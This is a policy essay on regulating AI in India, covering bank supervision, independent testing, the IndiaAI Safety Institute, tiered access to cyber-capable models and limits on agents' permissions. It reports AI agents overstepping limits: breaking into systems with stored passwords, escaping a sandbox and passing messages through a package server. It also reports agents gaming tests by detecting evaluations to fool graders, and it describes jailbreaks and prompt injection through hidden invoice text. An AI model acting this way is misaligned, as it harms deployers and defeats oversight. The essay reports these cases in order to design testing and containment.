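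The RBI's draft is guidance. It tells banks what they "should" do, and the RBI's formal directions prevail where the two conflict. Banks still have strong reasons to follow their supervisor's written expectations, but developers have much weaker ones because the draft affects them only through their contracts with banks. It says banks should use those contracts to secure technical documents and audit rights for themselves and the RBI.

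**Padmanabhuni's regulator** could go directly to the developer. It could demand tests in Indian languages before the agent went on sale. After the update, it could investigate why rejections had risen and order a fix, which would help every Indian bank that used the same agent. After the password incident, it could ask whether training had rewarded the agent for breaking in, which the bank has no way to find out.

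The bank would then answer to two authorities. If the new regulator cleared the agent but the RBI thought it too risky for lending, the bank would presumably have to obey the stricter one. The password controls would go unchecked if each authority assumed the other had checked them. Padmanabhuni's regulator would need a clear division of labour with the RBI from the start.

Mangalwedhe's scheme would change little for this bank. The RBI already expects most of what binding rules on credit would probably contain, and a law would mainly make those expectations easier to enforce. The scheme would matter much more in hiring, where employers have no supervisor comparable to the RBI, so official scrutiny currently protects job applicants from faulty agents less than it protects loan applicants.

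Public services are harder still because the state is the deployer. Jeet Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, argues for an Indian AI law that borrows the European Union's risk-based design and holds the state to the same standard as business. Mangalwedhe's inclusion of public services fits that aim, but a ministry that supervises its own agent would have a reason to be lenient. An independent regulator therefore seems more valuable for public services than for banking.

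### Delaying a release made abroad

An Indian regulator can't stop an American company from releasing a model in the United States. It could try to keep the model off the Indian market by ordering the company not to offer it in India, or by forbidding banks and other regulated organisations to use it until the regulator had cleared it. The ban on use is much easier to enforce, but it is a rule for deployers. So in practice the strongest power over developers in Padmanabhuni's proposal would rely on something close to Mangalwedhe's scheme.

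The threat of delay might still change what a developer does. A company that wants Indian banks as customers may agree to run tests in Marathi if it can't sell to them otherwise. A company that earns little in India may prefer to wait, or leave. Indian customers would then lose the new model's benefits, possibly including its help in finding security flaws, while attackers abroad would have it anyway. The threat would also have little force once a developer has published a model for anyone to download.

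Developers change models after release, and the Marathi fault in the example appears only after such a change. A regulator would miss the fault if it checked only new models, but would delay useful repairs if it checked every update. The most likely compromise is to require developers to announce material changes and keep the old version available while customers test the new one.

Control over releases would also have done little about the July attack, because most of the agents ran on an unreleased model. The danger came from an evaluation, which a regulator would demand before release. To cover such cases, a regulator would need authority over how developers run their tests, and only a foreign laboratory's own government has that authority over it. India could press those governments for stricter rules, or for quick warnings when a test goes wrong, but it could not inspect the laboratories.

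### Faults that arise in training

Mangalwedhe's scheme has the opposite weakness. A bank can't see whether training rewarded an agent for cheating, as it did at OpenAI, and it can't retrain the model. If the law holds the bank responsible for the result, the bank bears a risk that the developer created.

A deployer can still contain much of an agent's misbehaviour. The agent in the example could reach another lender's system only because it had access to a stored password, which the bank could have withheld. The bank could also have required an officer to approve every outside connection, and stopped any task that ran too long. None of these controls requires knowing why the agent misbehaves. OpenAI's tests of the setup around its own products suggest that such controls can matter a lot.

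Bias is harder to contain in this way because the agent causes harm while doing the job the bank gave it. The bank can compare rejection rates across groups and take the agent out of service if they diverge, but it needs the developer to find and fix the cause.

The RBI draft says that if a supplier discloses too little, the bank should identify the risk and limit its use of the model. This is sensible, and a large bank might use it to negotiate for more disclosure. But a rural co-operative bank, which the draft also covers, is unlikely to win audit rights from a big American developer by itself. A rule for all lenders has an advantage over voluntary standards here, because if no bank may use the agent for lending without the necessary documents, the developer has to provide them or give up the whole sector.

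The deployer should have to control what the agent can access and monitor what it does, and the developer should have to disclose known faults, report changes and repair the model. India can enforce the deployer's duties directly. It can partly enforce the developer's duties by making them a condition of selling to regulated sectors. This would be more modest than Padmanabhuni's regulator, but it would not have to wait for the systemic harm Mangalwedhe describes.

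### What compliance would cost

Mangalwedhe told Business Standard that a blanket AI law would impose costs on start-ups and global capability centres, but gave no figures, so the warning is more a reason to draft carefully than a quantified objection. Padmanabhuni isn't proposing a blanket law, since compliance would stay voluntary for low-risk uses. A start-up that summarises meeting notes should face few new costs under either plan.

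Under Padmanabhuni's plan, the law might treat a start-up that adapts a foreign model for lending as a developer and make it test abilities that it did not create and can't fully examine. The law could avoid this by holding the original developer responsible for the base model and the start-up for its changes. That would work only if the original developer shared its test results.

If the rules bound only deployers, the start-up would still carry some of the burden, because its customers would be banks that would pass their duties on to it through contracts. The RBI expects each lender to validate outside models itself, so a start-up that sells the same agent to 20 banks could face 20 rounds of questions and tests. For a company with a dozen staff, that could cost more than a single approval from a regulator.

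How the law would affect the global capability centres depends largely on what counts as deployment in India. A centre in Hyderabad might build an agent that only its parent company's staff in Ohio use. If the law covered all work done in India, the centre would have to meet Indian rules for a system that affects nobody in India, and the parent could move the work elsewhere. If the law covered only systems that affect people in India, the centre would avoid most of the burden, but the law might also miss an agent that ran from Hyderabad and broke into a foreign company. A narrow duty to secure any agent that operates from India would cover that case without applying all the rules on credit or hiring.

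Repeated testing is the cost lawmakers could reduce most easily. One authority could examine the base model once and share the results, leaving each bank to check its own setup, passwords and customers. The RBI's approach limits the saving, because a bank should validate the model even if it is already certified. That caution is reasonable because a model that works in one bank may fail with another bank's customers, but it doesn't require every bank to repeat all the tests.

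## Independent testing of AI systems

Testing is independent when the testers answer to neither the developer nor the deployer. A regulator with the power to demand tests still needs people who can run them. Mangalwedhe told Business Standard that India's first priority should be the ability to test AI systems independently, ahead of another set of principles. A month earlier, Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026) had called for stronger AI evaluation in India because frontier AI was becoming an operational and geopolitical risk.

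### What the writers want tested

Ravindran and Joshi want full-time experts to measure, monitor and inspect AI systems. Measuring means giving a system set tasks and counting what it does. Monitoring means watching it in everyday use, and inspecting means going through an organisation's records and safeguards. This work has to be continuous because developers keep updating their models, and a committee that met a few times a year would mostly be discussing versions no longer in use.

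Padmanabhuni is more concerned with what the tests cover. A speech system that understands callers in Delhi may fail with callers in Madurai, and a lending agent may treat two identical applications differently because the surnames suggest different castes or religions. A test written for the American market is unlikely to include caste. Testers can look for these problems by changing one detail at a time and comparing the results.

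Hindustan Times' *Companies need to prove their safety measures work* (2026), an opinion article of 18 September, makes the most demanding request. It calls for auditors to have full access both during laboratory testing and after deployment, because real-world data often makes models behave differently than they did in the laboratory. It also calls for continuous and transparent auditing.

"Full access" could include the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour), its training records, its written reasoning and its usage logs. Only the developer can provide most of these. Padmanabhuni's tests need much less access. Anyone with a paid account and good Indian test material could run most of them, so India could start now without waiting for an American company to open its records.

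### How a test of an agent works

A tester might want to know whether the loan-screening agent at the Mumbai bank will use a password it isn't allowed to use when it can't find a document.

The tester's access limits what a test can show. An ordinary customer account is enough to see what the agent does, but it may not show the model's full reasoning and won't show how the developer trained it. The tester also has to choose whether to test the model alone or the finished agent, which includes the bank's instructions, tools and filters. OpenAI's preliminary figures suggest that this choice can change the result more than a hundredfold. A bank should care mainly about the finished agent, while a regulator that wants to warn every bank would probably start with the model.

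Next, the tester builds an imitation of the agent's workplace. It might contain 50 invented loan applications, several without an income certificate, and a stored password that opens a mock-up of another lender's system. The agent gets the tools it would have at the bank. The imitation has to be convincing. It also has to be sealed off from real networks, unlike OpenAI's sandbox in July. An Indian laboratory that tested agents for hacking skill without strong containment could cause the kind of incident it was looking for.

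During each run, software records every file the agent opens, every command and every login, because the final answer alone would be misleading. An agent that broke into the other lender's system might hand in a complete and accurate file and look better than one that stopped and told the loan officer about the missing certificate. If the developer allows it, the tester also keeps the model's written reasoning, which can help distinguish a deliberate act from a mistake.

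Someone then has to score the records. A simple rule works for the password, because the agent either logged in or didn't, but the tester should still decide beforehand whether a failed attempt counts and whether the agent gets credit for admitting what it did. Subtler behaviour needs a human reader or a second AI model, and both make mistakes, as METR found with the July transcripts.

The result does little good if only the developer sees it. The bank needs the details to change its settings, and a regulator needs results in a form it can compare across models. But if testers publish the exact tasks, developers can train on them, and the next version may pass without being any safer. It seems sensible to publish the method, the number of runs and the failure rates, and to keep the tasks secret.

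Government testers are still working out their methods. According to NIST (2026), the American standards agency, government evaluators who met in San Diego in December 2025 reached a preliminary consensus on automated testing. The agency's AI centre had also released draft best practices for public comment.

### How many runs a test needs

Suppose an agent misbehaves in a fraction *p* of its runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* of them all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that the agent misbehaves at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have a 95% chance of seeing it misbehave, a tester needs at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) runs.

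The security start-up Gray Swan has published some realistic values for *p*. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios. The table uses these measured rates as if they were the true rates.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 373 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 72 |
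| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | 4 |

The less often a model misbehaves, the more runs a tester needs to catch it. A tester who stopped after 50 runs would have an 88% chance of seeing Fable 5.2 cheat, but only a 33% chance with Astra.

A clean test result is also weaker evidence than it seems. After 373 runs without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 0.8%. (As a rule of thumb, *n* clean runs rule out rates above about 3/*n*.) But a bank that put 10,000 applications a day through an agent with a failure rate just under 0.8% could still have nearly 80 failures a day. To rule out a rate of one in 100,000, the tester would need about 300,000 clean runs.

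These numbers rest on several assumptions, and agents can break all of them.

The formula's most obvious assumption is that runs are independent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together, so their runs were closer to one huge run than to hundreds of separate ones. A tester who uses the formula has to keep the runs apart, and needs different tests to find out what agents do in groups.

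The formula also holds only if every run has the same chance of failure. Gray Swan's 0.8% is an average, and an agent that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have the same average. A tester would need only 14 runs of the bad scenario to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure, but would never see one in the others. The variety of tasks therefore matters at least as much as the number of runs, and a test for Indian banks should use the kind of incomplete, multilingual files those banks get.

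Scoring mistakes can also increase the number of runs needed. If the scorer detects only half of the failures, a true failure rate of 0.8% appears as 0.4%, and the tester needs 748 runs instead of 373.

Padmanabhuni's tests compare groups, so they need a different calculation. If the agent rejects 20% of applications in English and 22% of equally good ones in Marathi, a tester would need about 6,500 applications in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. For a gap of five percentage points, the tester would need about 1,100 in each language. Submitting the same application twice, with only the language or the surname changed, can greatly reduce these numbers because the applicant's finances stay the same.

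Ten languages, two genders and four caste categories make 80 combinations, and 373 runs for each come to almost 30,000. Doing those runs is probably easier than writing the realistic applications needed in ten languages. An Indian institute could write them much better than a laboratory in London or San Francisco.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. If its true failure rate is *p*, and it detects a fraction *r* of its tests and never fails in those, testers will measure a failure rate of *p*(1 − *r*). For a model with a true rate of 4.1% that detects nine tests in ten, the measured rate falls to 0.41%, and testers need 730 runs instead of 72 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

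Extra runs don't fix the larger problem, which is that the tester would report a 0.41% failure rate for a model that fails ten times as often in real use. They would only make the wrong figure more precise. If the model recognises every test, no number of runs will reveal the fault.

Models can also cheat more when they detect that they are being tested. The agents in July behaved worse because they had detected the evaluation and were trying to fool its grader. An agent at a bank has no grader, though it may have a target to meet. A high cheating rate in a test is therefore a reason to examine the model more closely, but it doesn't directly predict how often the model will cheat at work.

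Testers can make their simulations more realistic or slip test cases into real work. They can also check the logs of real use, which strengthens the Hindustan Times article's case for access after deployment. A busy bank produces more runs in a week than most laboratories could pay for, and the agent is not being tested in those runs. But real cases are harder to score, because nobody knows the right answer in advance, and auditors would find a failure in the logs only after it had happened to a customer. The logs also contain customers' financial details, so an outside auditor would need strict rules about what to copy and keep.

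Each significant update requires repeating much of this testing. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods auditors use to test them.

### What the IndiaAI Safety Institute has done

India has a safety institute that ought to be doing this work, though the idea of one had a mixed reception at first. Chaudhuri (2024), in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, found that supporters hoped an institute would supply testing skills the government lacked and give developing countries more say in global standards. Sceptics in industry and government feared it would add another bureaucracy to a field already crowded with ministries. Chaudhuri preferred an institute that stayed out of regulation and might be based at a university.

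In December 2024 an opposition MP, Derek O'Brien, asked whether the institute would be an adviser rather than a regulator, and whether the government had settled how to choose its members. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology answered neither question directly in its written reply, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). It said the government had consulted industry, academics and others on the institute's scope and operating model.

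In January 2025, IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) said the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, would incubate the institute on a "hub and spoke" model, with universities and companies as the spokes. In May 2025 IndiaAI invited organisations to become partners, and it later extended the deadline to 9 July. Each partner would set up its own cell and do work the institute assigned.

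The institute's official mandate is to develop Indian tools and benchmarks, write frameworks and guidelines, train people, and prepare the country for the next generation of AI. It mentions measurement but not the testing of particular models before or after release. However, the list of subjects for partners, which fundsforNGOs reposted, includes "Testing & Evaluation" and "AI Metrology", the science of measuring AI systems.

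The mission has funded some relevant research through its Safe & Trusted AI pillar, which includes the institute. The first eight projects included ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit for auditing algorithms, and a framework for assessing the risks of language models. The government then chose five more from over 400 proposals, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI scales up safe AI efforts with cutting edge solutions* describes several of these, including two deepfake detectors, a study of gender bias in language models for farming, and Anvil, a tool that tests the safety of language models by attacking them.

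The farming study is close to what Padmanabhuni wants, and Anvil could become part of a testing laboratory. But the grant is for building the tool, and a laboratory would still need a team to use it on each new model and publish the results.

Judging by the budget, nobody seems to have planned for a large team. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026) lists ₹20.46 crore for the Safe & Trusted AI pillar over five years, about 0.2% of the ₹10,371.92 crore for the whole mission. (A crore is ten million, so ₹20.46 crore is a little over $2 million.) The mission set aside five times the pillar's amount for overheads and contingencies, and 96 times as much for the centre that is to develop Indian models.

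The pillar's budget is ₹20.46 crore, which the institute has to share with the research projects. The cabinet approved the mission in March 2024, before the institute existed, so the ministry may have found other money for the institute since. The mission as a whole has spent slowly. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) shows that the government cut the mission's 2025–26 budget from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore in its revised estimates, and set aside ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27. The government could probably pay for a serious testing team without raising the mission's total budget.

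Independence is a further problem. The institute belongs to the same mission that funds Indian AI models, under a ministry whose job includes promoting AI. Its partners can be companies and start-ups as well as universities. It would be fairly free to judge an American model, but a poor result for an Indian model would reflect badly on the mission. At a minimum, it would need a rule against partners testing their own or competitors' products, and the right to publish without the mission's approval.

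### Whether India has a safety institute

Business Standard reported in September that the government had established the IndiaAI Safety Institute. Eight days later, Hindustan Times published *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), though the two articles are easier to reconcile than their headlines suggest.

Business Standard is right about the institute's formal status. IndiaAI's page says the government has established it, and the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described it in March as already at work, with tools and frameworks still in development. But the Hindustan Times article defines safety institutes as organisations "designed to test AI models for risk" and to develop the science of measuring them. Against that standard, India's institute has a name, a mandate and some research grants, but the official descriptions don't mention a director, any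 staff, the chosen partners or a completed test of a frontier model.

The institute may have done work that it hasn't announced. Ravindran may know more, since he led the drafting of the guidelines that gave the institute its testing role, and the website of his Centre for Responsible AI has a page for it, *AISI (AI Safety Institute)*. But his call in September for full-time experts suggests that he doesn't think India already has them.

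The Hindustan Times article also warns that if India waits, others will define what AI safety means for the developing world. This has begun to happen in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, where governments that test AI compare their methods. The UK's AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members, including Kenya and Singapore. India is not one of them, although the members planned to continue their discussions at the AI summit it hosted in February 2026. Membership would give India a say in how governments test AI models, including whether the standard tests work in languages other than English, but it wouldn't give India access to anyone's models.

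### How the British institute compares

The AI Security Institute is the obvious model for the proposal in the Hindustan Times article. It grew out of a taskforce that the British government gave £100 million in 2023, roughly fifty times the five-year budget of India's Safe & Trusted AI pillar. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 frontier models. The British government also coordinates the international network.

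The institute began without any legal power to demand access to models. Developers voluntarily let it test some models before release, so a country can start serious testing before it passes an AI law. India would find this harder to copy than the budget comparison suggests, because companies have more reason to cooperate with testers who can tell them something new. An Indian institute would probably do better to start with tests that foreign laboratories do badly, such as those on Indian languages and caste, and use the results to ask for more access.

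India has already negotiated access to an AI model for testing software. In July the IT secretary, S. Krishnan, said that India was in talks with the United States about using Anthropic's restricted model to look for weaknesses in important Indian systems, as IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reports. Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that CERT-In now has the model and is using it in an isolated environment with limited data. Permission to test software with Mythos doesn't include access to the training records or internal logs needed to examine the model itself.

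When a developer publishes a model's weights for download, an Indian university can test the model without negotiating for access. It can run the model as often as it likes, with the filters on or off. The university still can't see how the developer trained the model, but it gets closer to full access than it is likely to get with the best American systems.

### What companies let outside evaluators see

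AI developers have given evaluators the most generous access so far. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

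OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This is an improvement on August, when METR had six days and a narrow brief at OpenAI. People who work inside a company for months can notice things nobody thought to put in a brief.

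Some redaction is reasonable, because a report that explained exactly how agents broke out of a sandbox would help future attackers, and companies have legitimate trade secrets. But companies might also use confidentiality to hide embarrassing findings. Evaluators could guard against this by marking each cut and saying whether the missing text would change their conclusions.

Delaying a test report can do as much harm as cutting parts of it. Leading developers now release models every few weeks, so a report held back for two months may describe a version that customers have stopped using. An Indian bank choosing an agent in the meantime would have only the developer's own account. A fixed limit on delays, perhaps 30 days for ordinary findings and longer for unfixed security holes, would remove most of the temptation to stall.

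The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power. A bank examiner reports to an authority that can order the bank to change, whereas METR can only publish and complain, and it has access because Anthropic chose to let it in. Padmanabhuni's regulator would have the power to order changes, at least for American models that Indian banks want to buy.

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that leading American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The agreement also sets January dates for standards on control and for board reviews. In September, Rubio-Licht (2026) had described in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry body to test advanced models before deployment, inspired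 by the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves.

An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to keep the company happy. Governments have dealt with the same problem in accounting, imperfectly, through licences and penalties for false reports. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed outside assessments could neglect the harms that most affect people, or do more to protect AI companies than the public. The warning applies strongly to India, because none of the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have named is Indian, and an American auditor with a deadline of 31 December is unlikely to start by testing how AI systems handle loan applications in Marathi.

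Indian buyers could still benefit from these audits. The RBI already advises banks to secure audit rights and technical documents from suppliers. A bank, or better a group of banks, could use supplier contracts to request the evaluators' full reports in confidence, including the redacted parts relevant to lending. They would then need someone in India who could read the reports critically and run the missing tests.

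## Tiered access to advanced AI

Ravindran and Joshi say India needs tiered access rules, among other things. Such rules can limit which people and organisations may use a powerful model, or they can limit which data and accounts an agent may access and which actions it may take, regardless of who is using it. Companies and governments were trying both approaches in 2026, though Ravindran and Joshi's design may differ from either.

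### Restricted models at Anthropic and OpenAI

Most of the models that companies restricted in 2026 are good at finding security flaws in software. An engineer trying to fix a flaw and an attacker trying to exploit it may type the same request, so the company has to consider who is asking.

In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of selected organisations so that they could repair their own systems before others had similar tools. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reports that by early June the group had grown to about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries. On 9 June, Anthropic released a public version, Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release.

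Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version for selected partners, run on the same underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. When a Fable user asked about certain sensitive topics, Claude passed the question to an older, less capable model. Tiers like these depend on their filters, because anyone who bypasses them (a "jailbreak") gets some of the top tier's abilities without applying for access.

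*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives an example of what each access level allows. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write attack code for a published software flaw. For an approved security worker, the same model wrote the code but would not use it on a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group, built the live attack and tried it on a test server. OpenAI had trained this version mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable.

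By late November 2026 the scheme had become Daybreak, which has two levels above standard access. OpenAI loosens the filters on some models for Daybreak Blue users, who do work such as malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red adds specialised cyber models and is normally open only to organisations. One of those models, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval.

OpenAI sets the access levels and decides on each application. Individuals must be at least 18 and need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. Organisations may have to describe their security skills and the defensive work they plan to do. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A large contract does not guarantee approval.

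OpenAI can withdraw a person's approved access if they turn off the required account protection or no longer have a suitable key. Reapplying doesn't guarantee that they will get it back, and support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI once removed Blue access from some individuals because of a fault in its own verification process, then apologised and told them to apply again.

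According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted organisations can get the model through the company's own verification programmes, and security teams can apply for advanced cyber abilities on several other Claude models.

### Screening before release in the United States

US President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a tier of access above the companies' own customers. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

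All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence. But Bhutia told Indian readers in *Why the Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation Is Ending* that Trump had made screening compulsory for all cutting-edge models.

The order gives two purposes for choosing partners, secure innovation and the protection of critical infrastructure, but sets no test that applicants could prepare for. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warns that developers have little means to contest a designation, because the record is classified and the order defines no standard. In early August, an official told CBS News that the administration had finalised the framework, but gave no details about it (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

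The order also has no procedure for revoking a partner's access. Ten days after Trump signed it, the government used its export-control powers to revoke access on a much larger scale.

### How Indian users lost access in June

On 12 June Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company could not apply the ban selectively, so it shut off both models for everyone.

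According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic believed the cause was a jailbreak that had exposed a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. The company had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but it accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

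American institutions regained access first. Lalitagauri Kulkarni, in a Business Standard column of 23 August, writes that more than 100 trusted US companies and institutions had access again in less than two weeks, after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards and agreed to work more closely with the authorities. Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*, writes that the worldwide shutdown lasted almost three weeks. The directive sorted users by nationality, so an Indian bank could have passed every security check and still lost access.

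Kulkarni worries mainly that a single provider holds so much advanced cyber capability, and asks whether access should depend on the market alone or also on government oversight and, where necessary, licences. Stronger evaluation in India, which Kulkarni wants, could help set sensible tiers for models sold there, but it would not restore access to a model that the US government had withheld.

Nitin Desai addresses that problem more directly in *Four priorities for India's AI policy* (Business Standard, 2026). He wants India to develop its own models and stop relying on computing power abroad. Besides security, his reasons include the flow of income to the owners of AI models and the political bias he sees in American and Chinese systems. He also wants Indian models to be relatively free of government control, though this may be hard if the government funds them.

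Desai says the real test of a domestic model is whether Indians use it instead of American and Chinese ones. To protect users against a foreign ban, it would also have to be good at the specific tasks they used the banned model for. For example, a chatbot that speaks excellent Tamil would be little help to a bank that had lost its best tool for finding security flaws.

Hosting AI models on servers in India is easier but solves less. Free Press Journal's *Claude Gets A Local Home In India* reports that Indian customers can now have Claude process their data on servers inside the country. The service covers Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, but not Fable or Mythos. Local servers would not have helped in June, because the ban applied to foreign nationals wherever they were.

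The Indian government responded to the June ban by starting work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure, according to Kumar in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*, describes proposals from others to go further and create a fund of $5 billion a year, more than twenty times the IndiaAI Mission's average annual budget. Stan also reports calls to use open models, which would cost far less. Once an Indian company has downloaded an open model, no foreign government can switch it off, but the model's developer can't control who uses it either.

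### Downloadable models and locked-out defenders

People who run a downloaded model on their own computers can remove its filters, and nobody checks who they are. Restrictions can push users towards such models. Aishwarya Lakshmi T reports that during the June shutdown, the start-up Lindy moved all its Claude traffic to China's DeepSeek, and Chinese open models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. Lindy was an ordinary customer in need of a working supplier, but an attacker could have made the same switch.

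Restricted releases can still give defenders a head start. Anthropic's selected partners had Mythos for about two months before Fable came out, enough time for a well-staffed software company to fix many flaws. That head start is much less useful to an electricity board that takes a year to replace its software, and useless to one whose suppliers were not among the partners.

The rules also slow down honest people more than criminals. An attacker can steal an approved account, find a jailbreak or download a model, while a defender who follows the rules has to apply and wait. Anthropic said Fable's safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that some of the requests they caught were harmless. Security teams probably trigger them much more often, because their normal work looks a lot like an attack. Some defenders can't apply at all, because OpenAI doesn't offer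 Daybreak in every region.

Vetting favours large organisations too. A Mumbai bank with a security department can describe its skills and planned work on an application form, but a district hospital with one IT employee will struggle to do so, even though it is probably easier to attack. Independent researchers face a firmer limit. In late November, OpenAI required Daybreak Red for looser filters on its newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and individuals could not apply for it.

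In its June order, the White House told American agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. India could do something similar through CERT-In, which already has access to Mythos. With a hospital's permission, a CERT-In team could test the hospital's systems and explain what to fix. This arrangement would fit OpenAI's terms better than a shared login would, because approved users may test other people's systems with explicit permission but may not pass on their access.

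India could also require suppliers that sell to banks and other regulated organisations to give reasons for withdrawing access and let a person review the decision. That would help a customer who had failed an identity check by mistake, but it would not have helped in June, when the supplier itself had no detailed explanation and had to comply the same evening. The only real protection against that is a second model that the bank has already tested and that doesn't depend on the same government.

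### Limits on what an agent can reach

Limits on an agent's permissions avoid most of these difficulties. The organisation that deploys the agent sets the limits without needing a foreign government's agreement, and they work on a downloaded model as well as on Claude or GPT.

Companies are already restricting what AI agents can do and which systems they can enter, and deciding when a person has to step in, according to Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026). The article's figures come from a survey of 500 companies worldwide by Infosys, the Indian IT company, and HfS Research, so they describe Indian practice only indirectly. Almost 60% of the companies said their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based tasks. Only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data, and only 16% thought their cybersecurity could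 readily handle threats specific to agents.

Business Standard links the caution to fear of rogue agents, but the survey also cites weak governance, poor access to data and unclear accountability. Some of these companies may simply not be ready to use agents. If so, they could loosen the limits once their data is in order, even if agents are no safer.

Arun Ramchandran, who runs the engineering company QBurst, told the newspaper that most companies should use cheaper and less capable models for now. Sharda Tickoo of the security company TrendAI focused more on containing the damage from a wrong decision. She described a choice between one "super agent" with full access and several agents that each do a single job. She thinks a kill switch should be the last line of defence.

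Several agents with limited access are usually safer than one with access to everything, but they can combine their permissions. If one agent can read salaries and another can send email, they could leak the payroll through a shared folder. OpenAI's agents used a package server as a message board, so a company should also check what its agents can pass to each other.

### An office agent with three permission levels

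Suppose a car-parts maker in Pune receives 200 supplier invoices a day and gives the work to an agent. It could set three levels of permission. (A lakh is 100,000.)

| Level | What the agent can do | What the clerk does | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Compare invoices with orders and list any mismatches | Makes every payment | A misleading list |
| Act with approval | Prepare payments | Approves or rejects each one | Approval without reading |
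| Act alone | Pay invoices under ₹10,000 to known suppliers, up to ₹7 lakh a day | Handles the rest and checks a sample | Repeated errors that nobody notices |

If each approval takes three minutes, 200 take ten hours. Suppose 150 of the invoices are small, averaging ₹4,000, and come from known suppliers. If the agent pays those without approval, it spends about ₹6 lakh on a normal day, and the clerk's work falls to two and a half hours. The time saved will be enough to tempt the company to move up a level.

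An invoice might arrive with hidden text that tells the agent to use a new bank account for the supplier. An agent with read-only permission might repeat the false details, but it can't send money. If a clerk must approve the payment, they have a good chance of spotting the fraud when the screen shows the old and new accounts side by side. An agent acting alone needs a firmer barrier, such as a payment system that accepts only accounts a person has entered.

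That barrier should be in the payment system, because an agent can misread or ignore its instructions. The agent must also have no way to find the clerk's password, which it could use to exceed its own permissions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used login details that people had left exposed.

The daily cap limits the cost of mistakes that get through. If the agent starts overpaying suppliers on a Friday and nobody checks the payments until Monday, it could pay out ₹21 lakh. A check every evening would cut that to ₹7 lakh. The company could probably recover much of the money because it knows the suppliers.

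The company also has to decide when to let the agent act alone. It might wait until the clerk has approved 1,000 payments in a row without a correction. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, that rules out error rates above about 0.3%. At 150 payments a day, the agent could still make nearly one mistake every two days, which is tolerable for a ₹4,000 invoice but not for the payroll. The count is worthless if the clerk has stopped reading the payments. The company could test for that by inserting a few wrong payments and seeing whether the clerk rejects them.

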